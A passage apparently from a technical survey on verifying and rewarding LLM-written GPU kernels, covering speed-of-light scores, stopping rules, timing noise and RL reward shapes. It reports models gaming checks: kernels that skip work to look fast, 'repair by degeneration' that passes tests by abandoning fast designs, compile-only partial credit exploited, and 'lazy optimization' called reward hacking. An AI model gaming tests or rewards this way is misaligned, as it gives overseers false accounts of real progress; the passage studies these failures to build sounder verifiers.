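The benchmark turns the limit into a score between 0 and 1:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}}{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}},$$

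where $T_k$ is the candidate kernel's measured time, $T_b$ is the baseline's time and $T_{\text{SOL}}$ is the hardware limit. A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the limit scores 1. A kernel that fails the correctness gate scores 0. The overall result is the arithmetic mean over all problems.

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A candidate that takes 75 closes half the gap, so its score is $1/(1 + 25/50) \approx 0.67$.

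| Candidate's time | Speedup | SOL score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50× | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.00× | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33× | 0.67 |
| 60 | 1.67× | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2.00× | 1.00 |

The same 1.33× speedup would score 0.58 if the limit were 10 microseconds and 0.96 if it were 74 microseconds. In general, the score for a speedup of $s$ ranges from $s/(1+s)$, when the limit is negligible, to 1, when the kernel reaches the limit.

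This makes it possible to estimate how far a kernel is from the limit when only its speedup and score are known. The software company Cursor worked with NVIDIA to run a group of agents on the benchmark, and Lin, Modi and colleagues report both numbers for two of the resulting kernels in *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*. (This is Wilson Lin of Cursor; Edward Lin led the SOL-ExecBench paper.) One kernel, a low-precision layer from a language model, had a speedup of 1.39× and a score of 0.58. That is the lowest score possible for its speedup, so the kernel was probably still many times slower than the limit. The other, an attention kernel, had a speedup of 1.84× and a score of 0.97. If both figures use the same baseline, it was within about 3% of the limit. The estimates are rough because the published figures average over several input sizes, but they support continuing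 to optimise the first kernel and stopping work on the second.

### Speedup and remaining headroom

Across the whole benchmark, speedup barely predicts how much improvement is left. Lin and colleagues compared each agent-written kernel's speedup over PyTorch with its distance from the limit, $T_k/T_{\text{SOL}}$, and found a correlation of only 0.10 on logarithmic scales. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the limit.

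PyTorch's distance from the limit varies widely across tasks and input sizes. It equals a kernel's speedup over PyTorch multiplied by the kernel's remaining distance from the limit. If a kernel is ten times faster than PyTorch and still ten times slower than the limit, PyTorch's code is 100 times slower than the limit. For a single task and input size, PyTorch's distance is fixed, so every gain in speed brings the kernel closer to the limit by the same factor. Knowing the limit therefore doesn't help a verifier rank two versions of one kernel, but it does help in deciding whether to keep working on that kernel or move to another.

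Lin and colleagues also compared the score with the fraction of the gap between PyTorch and the limit that each kernel had closed. The correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for speedup. A high correlation was almost guaranteed, because the baseline in that comparison was the PyTorch code, and a kernel that has closed a fraction $f$ of that gap then scores exactly $1/(2-f)$. A kernel can also close most of the gap and still have room for a large improvement. One that is three times as fast as PyTorch has closed at least two-thirds of the gap, even if it is still 100 times slower than the limit.

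The agent-written kernels had a median score of 0.732, so the median kernel had closed about 63% of the gap. Medians ranged from 0.688 for single operations to 0.789 for a set of kernels used to run language models. These kernels became the benchmark's scoring baselines, so a later score of 0.5 means matching one of them instead of matching PyTorch.

The change means that old and new scores can't be compared directly. Suppose the limit is 50, PyTorch takes 200 and the agent-written kernel takes 105. That kernel scores 0.73 against PyTorch. Once it becomes the baseline, a faster kernel that takes 93 scores only 0.56. The benchmark's operators also keep the scoring baselines private and may replace them with faster ones. During a search, telling the model $T_k/T_{\text{SOL}}$ is therefore more useful, because this ratio doesn't depend on a baseline.

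### Who leads SOL-ExecBench

Lin and colleagues rank submissions to the public leaderboard by SOL score. Cursor's system ranked first in April 2026, after three weeks of work on 27 GPUs. It beat the new baselines on 149 of the 235 problems, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.38× and a median score of 0.56.

In May, the company doubleAI overtook it. According to doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026), its system beat the baselines on 90% of problems after one day of search and was 2.24 times as fast on average. One attention kernel ran 14.9 times as fast as the baseline, essentially at the hardware limit.

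The most recent leader is CompoundingKernel, a system in which a language model directs many agents and keeps an archive of every correct kernel. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 the system ranked first on three of the benchmark's boards, those for single operations, multi-operation blocks and low-precision kernels. On the 209 problems in those categories, its kernels are 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's reference baseline. This figure isn't directly comparable with doubleAI's 2.24×, because it covers fewer problems and "reference" may mean the plain PyTorch code, which is much easier to beat.

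CompoundingKernel's agents received each problem's PyTorch definition but no official scores, so its success isn't evidence that a model writes faster kernels when it can see its SOL score. Dumoulin found that with more than a thousand agents running at once, progress depended on how quickly the system could take reliable measurements, and adding agents didn't help. One fix to how the system restarted its workers raised evaluations per hour 3.6-fold.

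### Using the limit to choose edits and to stop

Hari and colleagues did give models the limit during the search. They used 59 KernelBench problems, an H100 GPU and three OpenAI models, with 40 attempts per problem. A language model first wrote a report on each task's arithmetic, data movement and limit. Before each round, the agent compared its fastest correct kernel with that limit, listed possible changes, and ranked them by

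$$\text{priority} = \frac{\hat{S}^{\,1 + \max(0,\ \log_{10}(g/5))}}{R_{\text{impl}} \cdot R_{\text{perf}}}.$$

Here $\hat{S}$ is the speedup the agent expects from a change, and $g$ is the fastest kernel's time divided by the limit. The two $R$ terms score the risk that the change will be hard to implement and the risk that it won't make the code faster.

The exponent is larger when the code is far from the limit, which raises the scores of ambitious changes relative to safe ones. For example, a safe edit might have an expected speedup of 1.2× and a total risk of 1, while a redesign has an expected speedup of 3× and a total risk of 4. When the kernel is within five times the limit, the exponent is 1, so the safe edit scores 1.2 and the redesign 0.75. At 50 times the limit, the exponent is 2, so the safe edit scores 1.44 and the redesign 2.25.

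With this guidance, GPT-5-mini's average speedup over PyTorch rose from 1.27× to 1.56× and GPT-5's rose from 1.69× to 2.07×, but the average for GPT-5.2, the strongest model, fell slightly from 2.85× to 2.79×. In all these runs, the models wrote in μCUTLASS, a small language that hides most of the detail of NVIDIA's matrix code. The guidance included much more than the limit, such as a fixed sequence of planning steps and, in some versions, notes from earlier problems. When Hari and colleagues removed only the step that analyses the limit, GPT-5-mini's average fell from 1.56× to 1.20×. However, a second run of the complete system with a slightly different prompt reached only 1.22×, so the fall could be due to chance.

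There is better evidence that the limit can save effort. Hari and colleagues replayed the logs of finished runs to see what would have happened if the agent had stopped earlier. The table shows some results for GPT-5.2 with μCUTLASS and the guidance. Each stopping rule took effect only after the kernel was faster than PyTorch.

| Stop when the kernel is | Tokens saved | Share of the average speedup kept |
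|---|---|---|
| Within 1.25 times the limit | 15% | 99.6% |
| Within 2 times the limit | 20% | 97% |
| Within 4 times the limit | 42% | 90% |
| Within 2 times the limit, or no faster after 16 attempts | 36% | 94% |
| Within 2 times the limit, or no faster after 4 attempts | 61% | 85% |

In Hari and colleagues' experiments, the best stopping rule that kept at least 95% of the average speedup saved between 19% and 43% of tokens, depending on the set-up. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose each rule after seeing its results on the same problems. Part of the saving doesn't require knowing the hardware limit. GPT-5-mini's kernels seldom came close enough to the limit for a rule based on it to matter, but stopping after four attempts without progress saved about 30% of its tokens.

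A replay can only cut a run short, so it can't show whether an agent that was about to stop too early would have continued if it had known how much improvement was still possible. Testing this would require a new experiment in which agents decide when to stop and only some of them see the limit.

The limit also bounds how much more these searches could have improved the kernels. The fastest legitimate kernels found for each problem across all runs have a geometric mean speedup of 3.91×. Kernels that reached the limit on every problem would have a geometric mean speedup of 7.46×, so the best kernels found could be made faster by at most a factor of 1.9 on average.

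### Times below the limit

A measured time below the limit means that the timer missed something, the program skipped some of the work, or the limit is wrong.

For simple operations, anyone can do this check by hand. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100, which takes about 137 billion operations and moves 96 MB. At the chip's peak of roughly 989 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic alone takes 0.14 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.05 milliseconds is therefore impossible for an ordinary multiplication of those matrices.

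Hari and colleagues flag a kernel if its runtime is more than 10% below the limit, which leaves some room for timing errors. The limit must be based on the lowest precision the task allows. KernelBench's inputs are 32-bit numbers, but the agents could do the arithmetic in 16 bits, which is faster. With a limit based on 32-bit arithmetic, the check would have flagged legitimate kernels.

The check catches few cheats, because most of them aren't fast enough to beat the limit. If the limit is 10 microseconds and a kernel that does all the work takes 40, one that skips half of it might take 20 and still pass. Hari and colleagues therefore also had a language model review each kernel's code, using the report on how much arithmetic and data movement the task should involve. They also checked for submissions made entirely of library calls. Without these filters, GPT-5.2's average speedup with μCUTLASS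 alone would have been 5.34× instead of 2.85×.

A time below the calculated limit should lead to a review, not an automatic rejection, because the limit can be wrong. Suppose the PyTorch code multiplies two matrices $A$ and $B$, then multiplies the result by a vector $x$. Calculating $A(Bx)$ instead of $(AB)x$ gives the same answer apart from rounding. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this cuts the arithmetic from 137 billion operations to 67 million. On an H100, a limit based on the original operations would be about 0.14 milliseconds, but the rearranged version needs only the 0.02 milliseconds it takes to read the two matrices. Rejecting this legitimate optimisation would teach the model to avoid better algorithms. SOL-ExecBench's paper treats such a time as a reason to check both the limit and the kernel, whereas Cursor's account says the benchmark invalidates the result.

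### Where the limit misleads

SOLAR calculates the minimum running time from the sizes of arrays, not the values in them. If an input contains many zeros or repeated values, a program may be able to skip arithmetic or compress the data, and the true minimum is then lower than the calculated one. The KernelBench problems whose answer is always zero are an extreme case. One of them multiplies two matrices and later subtracts each result from itself. The true minimum is the time needed to write an array of zeros, but the calculated minimum includes the full matrix multiplication.

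Other omissions make the limit too low to reach. A chip may slow down when it hits its power or temperature limit, so it can't always sustain its peak rate. The formula also leaves out the time needed to start a kernel and the delay before the first data arrives. Adding two arrays of 1,000 numbers moves 12,000 bytes, which takes 1.5 nanoseconds at 8 TB per second, but a real kernel takes at least a microsecond or so. A model told that its kernel is several hundred times slower than the hardware allows might search indefinitely for an improvement that doesn't exist. A verifier can reduce this problem by timing an empty kernel on the same machine and treating that time as the minimum.

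The calculation is much harder for ordinary software. A neural-network layer does a known amount of arithmetic on arrays of known size, but a program that parses text or looks up records follows different paths for different data, and it may spend much of its time creating objects or following pointers. Suppose a data-analysis script takes ten seconds to process a 1 GB table on a machine that can read 100 GB per second. The roofline limit would be 10 milliseconds, but that figure assumes the program only reads the table once, so it doesn't show whether a good implementation would take five seconds or a tenth of a second.

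### An expert's result as a target

For repositories, GSO and SWE-fficiency therefore compare a model's patch with a human expert's. The expert's run time has a clear advantage over a calculated limit because somebody has achieved it in the real software, with all the delays that a roofline leaves out. If the model's patch takes four times as long to run as the expert's, a large improvement is certainly possible.

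But an expert's result is a target that a model can beat, as two models did on one of the Kafka tasks. The same is true of kernels. Cursor's agents wrote a matrix multiplication kernel that reached 86% of the speed of NVIDIA's hand-tuned cuBLAS library but was up to 9% faster than the library on some small inputs.

Matching the expert's time isn't a reason to stop, because the expert may have stopped before reaching the fastest version. If a program takes ten seconds, the expert's version takes five and the best possible version takes half a second, a model that matches the expert gets full marks even though a further tenfold improvement is possible. A time well below the expert's may justify a closer look at the patch, but it isn't proof of cheating.

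Outside a benchmark there is usually no expert patch, but a verifier can sometimes measure a substitute. It can time another library that performs the same operation on the same data, which gives the model a speed to aim for. If a program must read a new file on every run, the time to read the file alone is a rough minimum for its running time. Both figures are less general than a hardware limit, but they are measured on the machine in question, and the verifier can give them to the model and explain plainly what each one measures.

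## Turning measurements into acceptance decisions and training rewards

During a search, the verifier's measurements determine which version of the code to keep. During training, they become a reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to update the model's weights. A wrong decision in a search spoils one patch, but a badly designed reward can give the model a habit that affects every later patch.

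### Keeping the best version

A search loop like PerfAgent's rebuilds, tests and times every change, and keeps the fastest correct version. Each change should go into a clean copy of the code, because compiled files from an earlier attempt can hide a broken build.

When a model revises code repeatedly, its last version is often worse than an earlier one. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to write Triton kernels over several rounds of feedback, then ran its 14-billion-parameter model for more rounds than in training. On KernelBench's Level 2 tasks, 31.6% of the final versions were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as eager PyTorch. Counting the best version from any round instead raised that share to 47.8%, and the share at least twice as fast from 3.0% to 12.5%.

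Their system also uses the rewards to choose which earlier versions the model sees. It stores them all but puts only the four with the highest rewards in the prompt. Over many rounds, this worked better than including the whole history, which eventually approaches the prompt's length limit.

### Timing the winner again

Picking the fastest of many candidates also tends to select a lucky measurement. Suppose 20 candidates are all as fast as the baseline, and the harness times each one once, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 5%. The lowest of the 20 times is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the winner appears to take about 9% less time than the baseline.

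| Equally fast candidates | Apparent saving of the winner, 5% noise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 9.3% |
| 100 | 12.5% |

Timing the winner again removes this bias, because the luck of the first measurement doesn't carry over to fresh runs. The fresh times must replace the old ones, since averaging the two sets would keep part of the bias.

Timing noise varies a lot between programs. In *CUDA Beaver*, Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) launched 196 model-repaired GPU programs ten times each. Although most launches already averaged many timed runs, results varied between launches by 0.8% for the median program and by at least 9.3% for the noisiest tenth. Picking the fastest measurement from 20 equally fast candidates would produce an apparent saving of about 1.5% with 0.8% noise and about 17% with 9.3% noise.

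When the candidates' true run times differ, part of the winner's measured lead is real. If those times vary by 5% and the noise is also 5%, about half of the lead should remain in a second measurement.

A lucky time can also block later progress. Suppose the best version truly takes 100 milliseconds but has a recorded time of 91. A new version that truly takes 95 will beat that record only about 20% of the time. If the harness times both versions again side by side, running each once, the new one measures faster about 77% of the time, and more runs would raise that percentage.

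A search can limit the extra timing by measuring every candidate briefly and then timing only the fastest few again. If three finalists are equally fast, picking the one with the best time over ten fresh runs each still exaggerates the saving by about 1.3%, so a published speedup should come from another set of runs made after the final choice.

Selection may have added a little to the 47.8% in Liu, Xu and colleagues' results. Unless the winners are timed again, every round gives noise another chance to push a kernel with a true speedup of 1.17× above 1.2×. Noise of that size could hardly explain the fourfold rise in kernels that were at least twice as fast.

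### Repairs that pass the tests but lose speed

A search often produces a fast design that doesn't work yet, and the model then has to repair it. One way is to replace it with a simple, slow design. Li, Fazzini and colleagues call this "repair by degeneration".

The researchers collected 213 faulty CUDA programs, most of them written by language models. In each task, a model got the program, its error output and the build and test commands, and had up to five attempts to repair a single file. They then varied how fast a correct repair had to be, relative to a reference implementation, to count as a success. The table shows results for three of the seven models.

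| Minimum speed | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6-Plus | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.1× | 37.5% | 31.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.7× | 30.0% | 22.0% | 13.5% |
| 1.0× | 24.5% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| 1.5× | 15.5% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

About a third of GPT-5.4's correct repairs ran at less than a tenth of the reference's speed, which timing noise can't explain. The other models seldom produced repairs that slow, but they also repaired far fewer programs. GPT-5.4 may have used slow designs on tasks that the others failed.

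A slow repaired program doesn't prove that the model abandoned a fast design, since the faulty program may have had a slow design too. To address this, Li, Fazzini and colleagues compared repairs that passed on the first attempt with those that passed later. Across the models, roughly a third of the later repairs were slower than the reference, ranging from 9.1% to 56.2% for individual models. But the loop stops at the first pass, so the early and late repairs belong to different tasks, and the late ones are probably harder. Comparing each program's structure before and after repair would give better evidence.

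In a search loop, the keep-the-best rule stops a slow repair from replacing a faster correct version, but the model can still build its next edits on the slow repair. The verifier should therefore report the repair's speed relative to the best correct version, for example "all tests pass, 0.08× the speed of version 3". The model can then go back to the fast but faulty version and look for the bug.

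### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task and the verifier gives each attempt a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, "better" means better than the group's average. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average for the group. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation.

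Suppose four attempts earn 0, 0.4, 1.4 and 2.2. Their average is 1.0, so their advantages before any division are −1.0, −0.6, 0.4 and 1.2. Training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

That happens often when a task is hard. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels for AMD's GPUs. They estimate that only about 6% of attempts succeed at the start of such training. If the verifier gave 1 for a correct kernel and 0 for anything else, all eight attempts in a group would fail about 61% of the time ($0.94^8$). They therefore give partial credit for code that compiles:

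$$r = \underbrace{0.4}_{\text{compiles}} + \underbrace{1.0}_{\text{correct}} + \underbrace{\min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right)}_{\text{speed bonus}}.$$

A kernel earns each part only if it meets the condition, and the bonus applies to correct kernels with a speedup $s$ of at least 1.

| Result | Speed bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | 0 | 0 |
| Compiles, wrong output | 0 | 0.4 |
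| Correct, 1× | 0 | 1.4 |
| Correct, 1.1× | 0.007 | 1.407 |
| Correct, 2× | 0.375 | 1.775 |
| Correct, 4× or faster | 1.5 | 2.9 |

Making a wrong kernel correct earns 1.0, about 140 times the 0.007 earned by making a correct kernel 10% faster. Since the speed bonus starts at 1×, a correct kernel running at a tenth of the baseline's speed presumably still earns the full 1.4, so this reward wouldn't discourage the slow repairs that Li, Fazzini and colleagues describe.

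The formula also stops rewarding improvement beyond a 4× speedup. Liu, Huang and colleagues say that typical speedups during training stayed well below this cap. But in four of the five worked examples in their paper, the final kernel's speedup over PyTorch was between 4.22× and 9.13×, so all four earn the same reward of 2.9.

On the task of optimising a set of existing AMD kernels, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct results from 70% to 84%. The average speedup of the ten best correct results rose only from 1.06× to 1.14×, which fits the formula's emphasis on correctness. On a benchmark of Triton kernels, however, correctness rose from 10.3% to 33.2% and average speedup from 1.19× to 1.46×. The paper doesn't compare this bonus with a differently shaped one, so the effect of the shape is unclear.

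### How much risk each formula encourages

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward to train a 32-billion-parameter model of the same name on 180 KernelBench tasks. The reward is $0.3 + s$ for a correct kernel and zero for an incorrect one. Liu, Xu and colleagues started from a reward of $1 + \min(s, 3)$ for a correct kernel.

The table compares these formulas by how much risk they make worthwhile. Suppose a model can submit a safe version at 1× or try for a faster one that might be wrong. For each formula, the table shows the highest chance of failure at which trying for the faster version still earns more on average. The AMDKernelVault figure assumes that the failed version at least compiles.

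| Speedup attempted | AMDKernelVault | Kevin | Dr. Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 0.7% | 7% | 5% |
| 2× | 27% | 43% | 33% |
| 4× | 60% | 70% | 50% |

Almost any edit has more than a 0.7% chance of breaking a kernel, so AMDKernelVault's formula does little to encourage small gains. That may be acceptable when large gains are available, but the formula would be a poor choice for code that experts have already tuned.

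Training over several rounds makes a risky attempt safer, because the model can repair it later. Baronio and colleagues credit each round with its own score plus a share of the later scores:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} 0.4^{\,i-t}\, r_i.$$

If three rounds score 0, 1.3 and 2.3, the first earns a reward of $0 + 0.4 \times 1.3 + 0.16 \times 2.3 \approx 0.89$, even though its kernel was wrong. On 100 test tasks, with 16 searches of eight rounds each, this model solved 82%, the same as a version trained on single attempts. But its average speedup, counting unsolved tasks as zero, was 1.10×, compared with 0.85× for the single-attempt version. Baronio and colleagues suggest that single-attempt training had led the model to favour correctness over riskier designs.

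Partial credit had opposite effects in the two projects. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded code that merely compiled or ran, the model began to produce kernels that compiled but weren't correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues found partial credit essential. One possible reason for the difference is that Baronio and colleagues kept the division by the standard deviation, while Liu, Huang and colleagues dropped it. Suppose half of a group compiles and no attempt is correct. With the division, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the group had been correct, but without it they are only +0.2 and −0.2. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the two projects also used different models and programming languages.

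### Optimising only the easy part

A model can earn most of these rewards without optimising the slow part of a task. Many Level 2 tasks combine a slow operation, such as a convolution, with several fast ones. Baronio and colleagues saw their model fuse the fast operations and leave the convolution to PyTorch. They treated this as reward hacking and gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in operations.

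That rule forces the model to attempt the hard part, but it also stops the model from calling NVIDIA's library for convolutions, even where the model can't write one as fast. The library's convolutions are highly tuned, and the fastest program may well call them and fuse the operations around them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern and call it "lazy optimization". During training, the share of kernels faster than PyTorch kept rising, while the share at least 1.2× as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The two shares also differed widely for AutoTriton, an earlier model trained for correctness alone. It beat PyTorch on 30.6% of Level 2 attempts, but reached 1.2× on only 9.2%.

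In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. The new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time.

### Putting the profile into the reward

Liu, Xu and colleagues first considered whether unstable training had caused the plateau. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights can give slightly different probabilities for the same text. The researchers discarded attempts where these probabilities differed too much. This made training steadier but didn't raise the ceiling on 1.2× speedups, so they changed the reward.

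For each correct program, the verifier runs a profiler and adds up the GPU time spent in kernels that the model wrote. It divides this by the program's total GPU time to get the profiling ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}.$$

The ratio was 0.00014 in the example with the simple sum. In another example, where the model had fused most of the operations, it was 0.8615. The reward for a correct kernel becomes

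$$R = 1 + \min(s, 3) + \text{PR}.$$

If the first program had a speedup of 1.02× and the second 1.30× (invented figures), their rewards would be 2.02 and 2.30 without the profiling term, and 2.02 and 3.16 with it. The term makes the difference between the rewards about four times as large.

The second step removes lazy attempts from the training data. The training algorithm keeps each attempt with probability

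$$p = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{PR} - 0.3}{0.1},\ 0,\ 1\right),$$

where "clip" limits the result to between 0 and 1. It never keeps an attempt with a ratio of 0.3 or less, keeps half of those at 0.35, and keeps all of those at 0.4 or more. This gradual cutoff gave better results than a sharp one at 0.3.

Adding both steps clearly raised the share of kernels that reached 1.2×, but the paper shows this comparison only as training curves, without final figures for each component. In the overall results for Level 2, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 1.2× on 5.6% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 20.0% afterwards. The larger model reached 25.6%. The rise from 5.6% to 20.0% reflects every part of the training, so it overstates what the profiler contributed.

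Most of these gains were over a weak baseline. When Liu, Xu and colleagues compared the larger model's kernels with PyTorch's compiler, only 1.9% of Level 2 attempts reached a 1.2× speedup, compared with 3.6% for GPT-5. The compiler already performs much of the fusion that the model learned in training.

The profiling ratio also measures how much of the program the model rewrote, not how much faster it became. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that the speedup term dominates because the ratio can't exceed 1. But when speedups are close to 1×, the ratio can easily matter more. Suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds, nine of them in a well-tuned library convolution:

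| Choice | New time | Speedup | PR | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the library convolution, halve the rest | 9.5 ms | 1.05× | 0.05 | 2.11 |
| Replace everything, with a convolution that takes 20 ms | 20.5 ms | 0.49× | 1.00 | 2.49 |

The reward is higher for the program that takes twice as long, and the sampling rule discards the faster one. The published results suggest that this was not the main influence on training, since the share of kernels faster than PyTorch rose substantially. The model sometimes tried to write its own convolutions, but in the fused example it used the library's. A simple safeguard would be to add the profiling ratio only when the program beats the baseline. The first choice would still receive a reward of 2.11, while the second would receive 1.49.

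### What timing noise does to a reward

A training reward can tolerate more random error than an acceptance decision, which has to be right for one particular patch. This is because training averages over thousands of attempts, and random errors don't consistently favour any one kind of code. Noise still slows learning, and if the model can cause a timing error that raises its reward, training will reinforce that behaviour.

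The shape of the reward function determines how much timing noise affects the reward. The table shows how much the reward rises if noise makes a correct kernel look 5% faster than it is.

| True speedup | $s$ | $\min(s, 3)$ | $\log_2 s$ | AMDKernelVault's bonus | 1 point at 1.2× or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 1.15× | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2× | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 |
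| 10× | 0.50 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is the speedup itself, the fastest kernels produce the largest errors, and a single timing fault can dominate a group. Suppose 15 attempts run at 1× and a fault makes the sixteenth appear to run at 18×. Under Kevin's formula, the average reward rises from 1.3 to about 2.4, so each of the other 15 attempts gets an advantage of about −1.1 before any division by the group's standard deviation. With a cap at 3×, as in Dr. Kernel, the same fault lowers their advantages by only about 0.13. Liu, Xu and colleagues introduced the cap for this reason and because speedups above 3× were rare. However, the cap gives the model no extra reward for improving a kernel from 3× to 6×.

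A logarithmic reward gives equal credit for equal ratios, so going from 1× to 2× earns as much as going from 4× to 8×, and a given percentage of noise changes the reward by the same amount at any speed. It also removes the upward bias that comes from averaging ratios, because the logarithms of 2× and 0.5× average to zero.

AMDKernelVault squares the logarithm, which makes the bonus almost flat near 1×, so noise and real gains of a few per cent both have little effect there. The formula can't distinguish them because a single timing doesn't contain enough information.

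Noise affects a threshold reward only near the cutoff, where results are as unstable as under GSO's 1.2× rule. With 5% noise, a kernel whose true speedup is 1.15× earns the point about one time in five. The model also gets no credit for progress below the cutoff or beyond it. Replacing the single threshold with several smaller steps would reduce both problems, and the verifier could do additional runs only for kernels whose measured speedup is close to a step.

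Dividing by the standard deviation can undo the benefit of a well-shaped reward. Suppose every attempt in a group is correct and equally fast, and noise spreads the rewards between 1.400 and 1.402. The division scales those differences up to advantages of ordinary size, so the model trains on noise. Liu, Huang and colleagues reported that training collapsed with the division and that removing it solved the problem.

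### Checks before deployment

The correctness gate used in search or training is often too weak for code that people will rely on. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, applied twelve checks to 2,638 generated kernels that a public system had already accepted as correct. Of these kernels, 62.1% failed at least one check, and 39.5% were broken regardless of the numerical tolerance chosen.

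Typical faults included returning an ordinary number where the right answer is infinite or undefined, giving different results from run to run, failing at other array sizes, and adding up numbers in 16-bit precision where the reference uses 32-bit. The usual test, with a few random inputs at one size, accepted 1,487 kernels that the stricter verifier rejected. It rejected only 14 that the stricter verifier accepted. Some of these faults may not matter to a particular user, such as one whose data never contains undefined values, but the user should decide that before the kernel goes into service.

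Choosing the fastest kernel makes a weak correctness test more dangerous, because kernels that leave out a check for special cases or use lower precision often run faster. If 40% of the accepted kernels are broken, the share among the fastest may be higher. The strictest tests should therefore run on the final choice, even if it passed a quicker test in every round of the search.

Companies that deploy generated kernels describe validation as a separate step. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) presents a system of agents that automates writing and validating specialised kernels. AMD's *GEAK v4* reports that the company's kernel agent tests and times each edit, keeps what works, and then validates the result on the actual system, which can be a live server running vLLM or SGLang. That last step can catch kernels that are fast in isolation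 but slow in the application.

LinkedIn has kept people in the process. ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026) describes three agent workflows for Liger Kernel, the company's open-source kernel library. One creates kernels, one integrates them into models, and one improves their speed. The workflows have contributed new kernels with speedups of 1.9× to 3.2×, and the model integrations needed only human review.

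A reviewer can judge things that tests and timers don't measure, such as whether the team can maintain the new code and whether the workload resembles what users run. To do this well, the reviewer needs the fresh timings and their spread, the input sizes and values tested, and any unresolved checks. The team should also keep the old kernel available so it can switch back if an untested input causes an error.

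## Deciding whether richer feedback is worth its cost

Every measurement a verifier adds takes machine time to collect and tokens to read. The same resources could go to more timed runs or another attempt at the task, so richer feedback is worthwhile only if it helps more than either of those would.

### What feedback costs

The machine time depends on the kind of measurement. Suppose a library takes two minutes to build and three to test, and the verifier times a ten-second workload 36 times, for a total of eleven minutes per patch. A sampling profile like PerfAgent's adds about ten seconds, or 1.5%. Hardware counters can add much more. Collecting all of them made CudaForge take 50% longer.

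A feedback report costs more than its length suggests, because an agent resends its whole context to the model at every step. Providers typically charge a tenth of the normal price for text they have already processed. If a 2,000-token profile stays in the context for 50 steps, it costs as much as 11,800 new tokens (2,000 for the first step and 200 for each of the other 49).

Feedback can also distract the model from the code, as KernelPro's raw counter values seem to have done. Extra tools can have a similar effect in other kinds of work. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents with the same underlying model failed tasks they had previously solved after gaining more tools, skills or helper agents, with losses of up to 34.7%.

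### Changing one part of the set-up at a time

In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual changes to an agent help. Their benchmark has 722 kernels, which here include CPU routines from scientific programs and GPU code. In each comparison, an agent works on the same 20 to 40 kernels with and without one change, and a separate program grades the answers on hidden inputs. They tested eight kinds of change, including profiling tools, programming guides and different agent software, with three open-weight models: Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and gpt-oss-120b.

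Of 48 comparisons, only six showed a significant change in speed, and nine showed a significant change in token cost. (The first version of the paper, which Budanaz and colleagues posted in October 2026, had 40 comparisons, with two significant changes in speed and cost changes of up to 3×.) These are the six speed changes:

| Change to the set-up | Model and language | Speed | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
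| Programming guide | Qwen, C | 1.22× | No significant change |
| Programming guide | Kimi, Fortran | 1.21× | No significant change |
| Source code rewritten to expose parallel work | gpt-oss, C | 1.23× | No significant change |
| No speed feedback, and one submission instead of many | Kimi, C | 0.83× | 2.65× lower |
| Task presented as a Git repository | Kimi, C | 0.78× | 1.99× lower |
| Profiling tools and instructions | Qwen, HIP (AMD's GPU language) | 0.64× | No significant change |

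The only statistically significant effect of the profiling tools on speed was a slowdown. Across the seven comparisons that tested them, the average speed ratio was 0.96×, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84× to 1.09×. For Qwen alone, the ratio ranged from 0.64× in HIP to 1.57× in Fortran, but the Fortran gain was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Given the pooled interval, an average gain of much more than 9% is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

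Most of the individual comparisons could detect only large effects, because agents' results vary so much. When Qwen attempted the same text-search routine 20 times with the same set-up, its speedups ranged from 0.51× to 99.5×. Budanaz and colleagues calculate the smallest speed ratio that a comparison can reliably detect as

$$\exp\left(\frac{2.8\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

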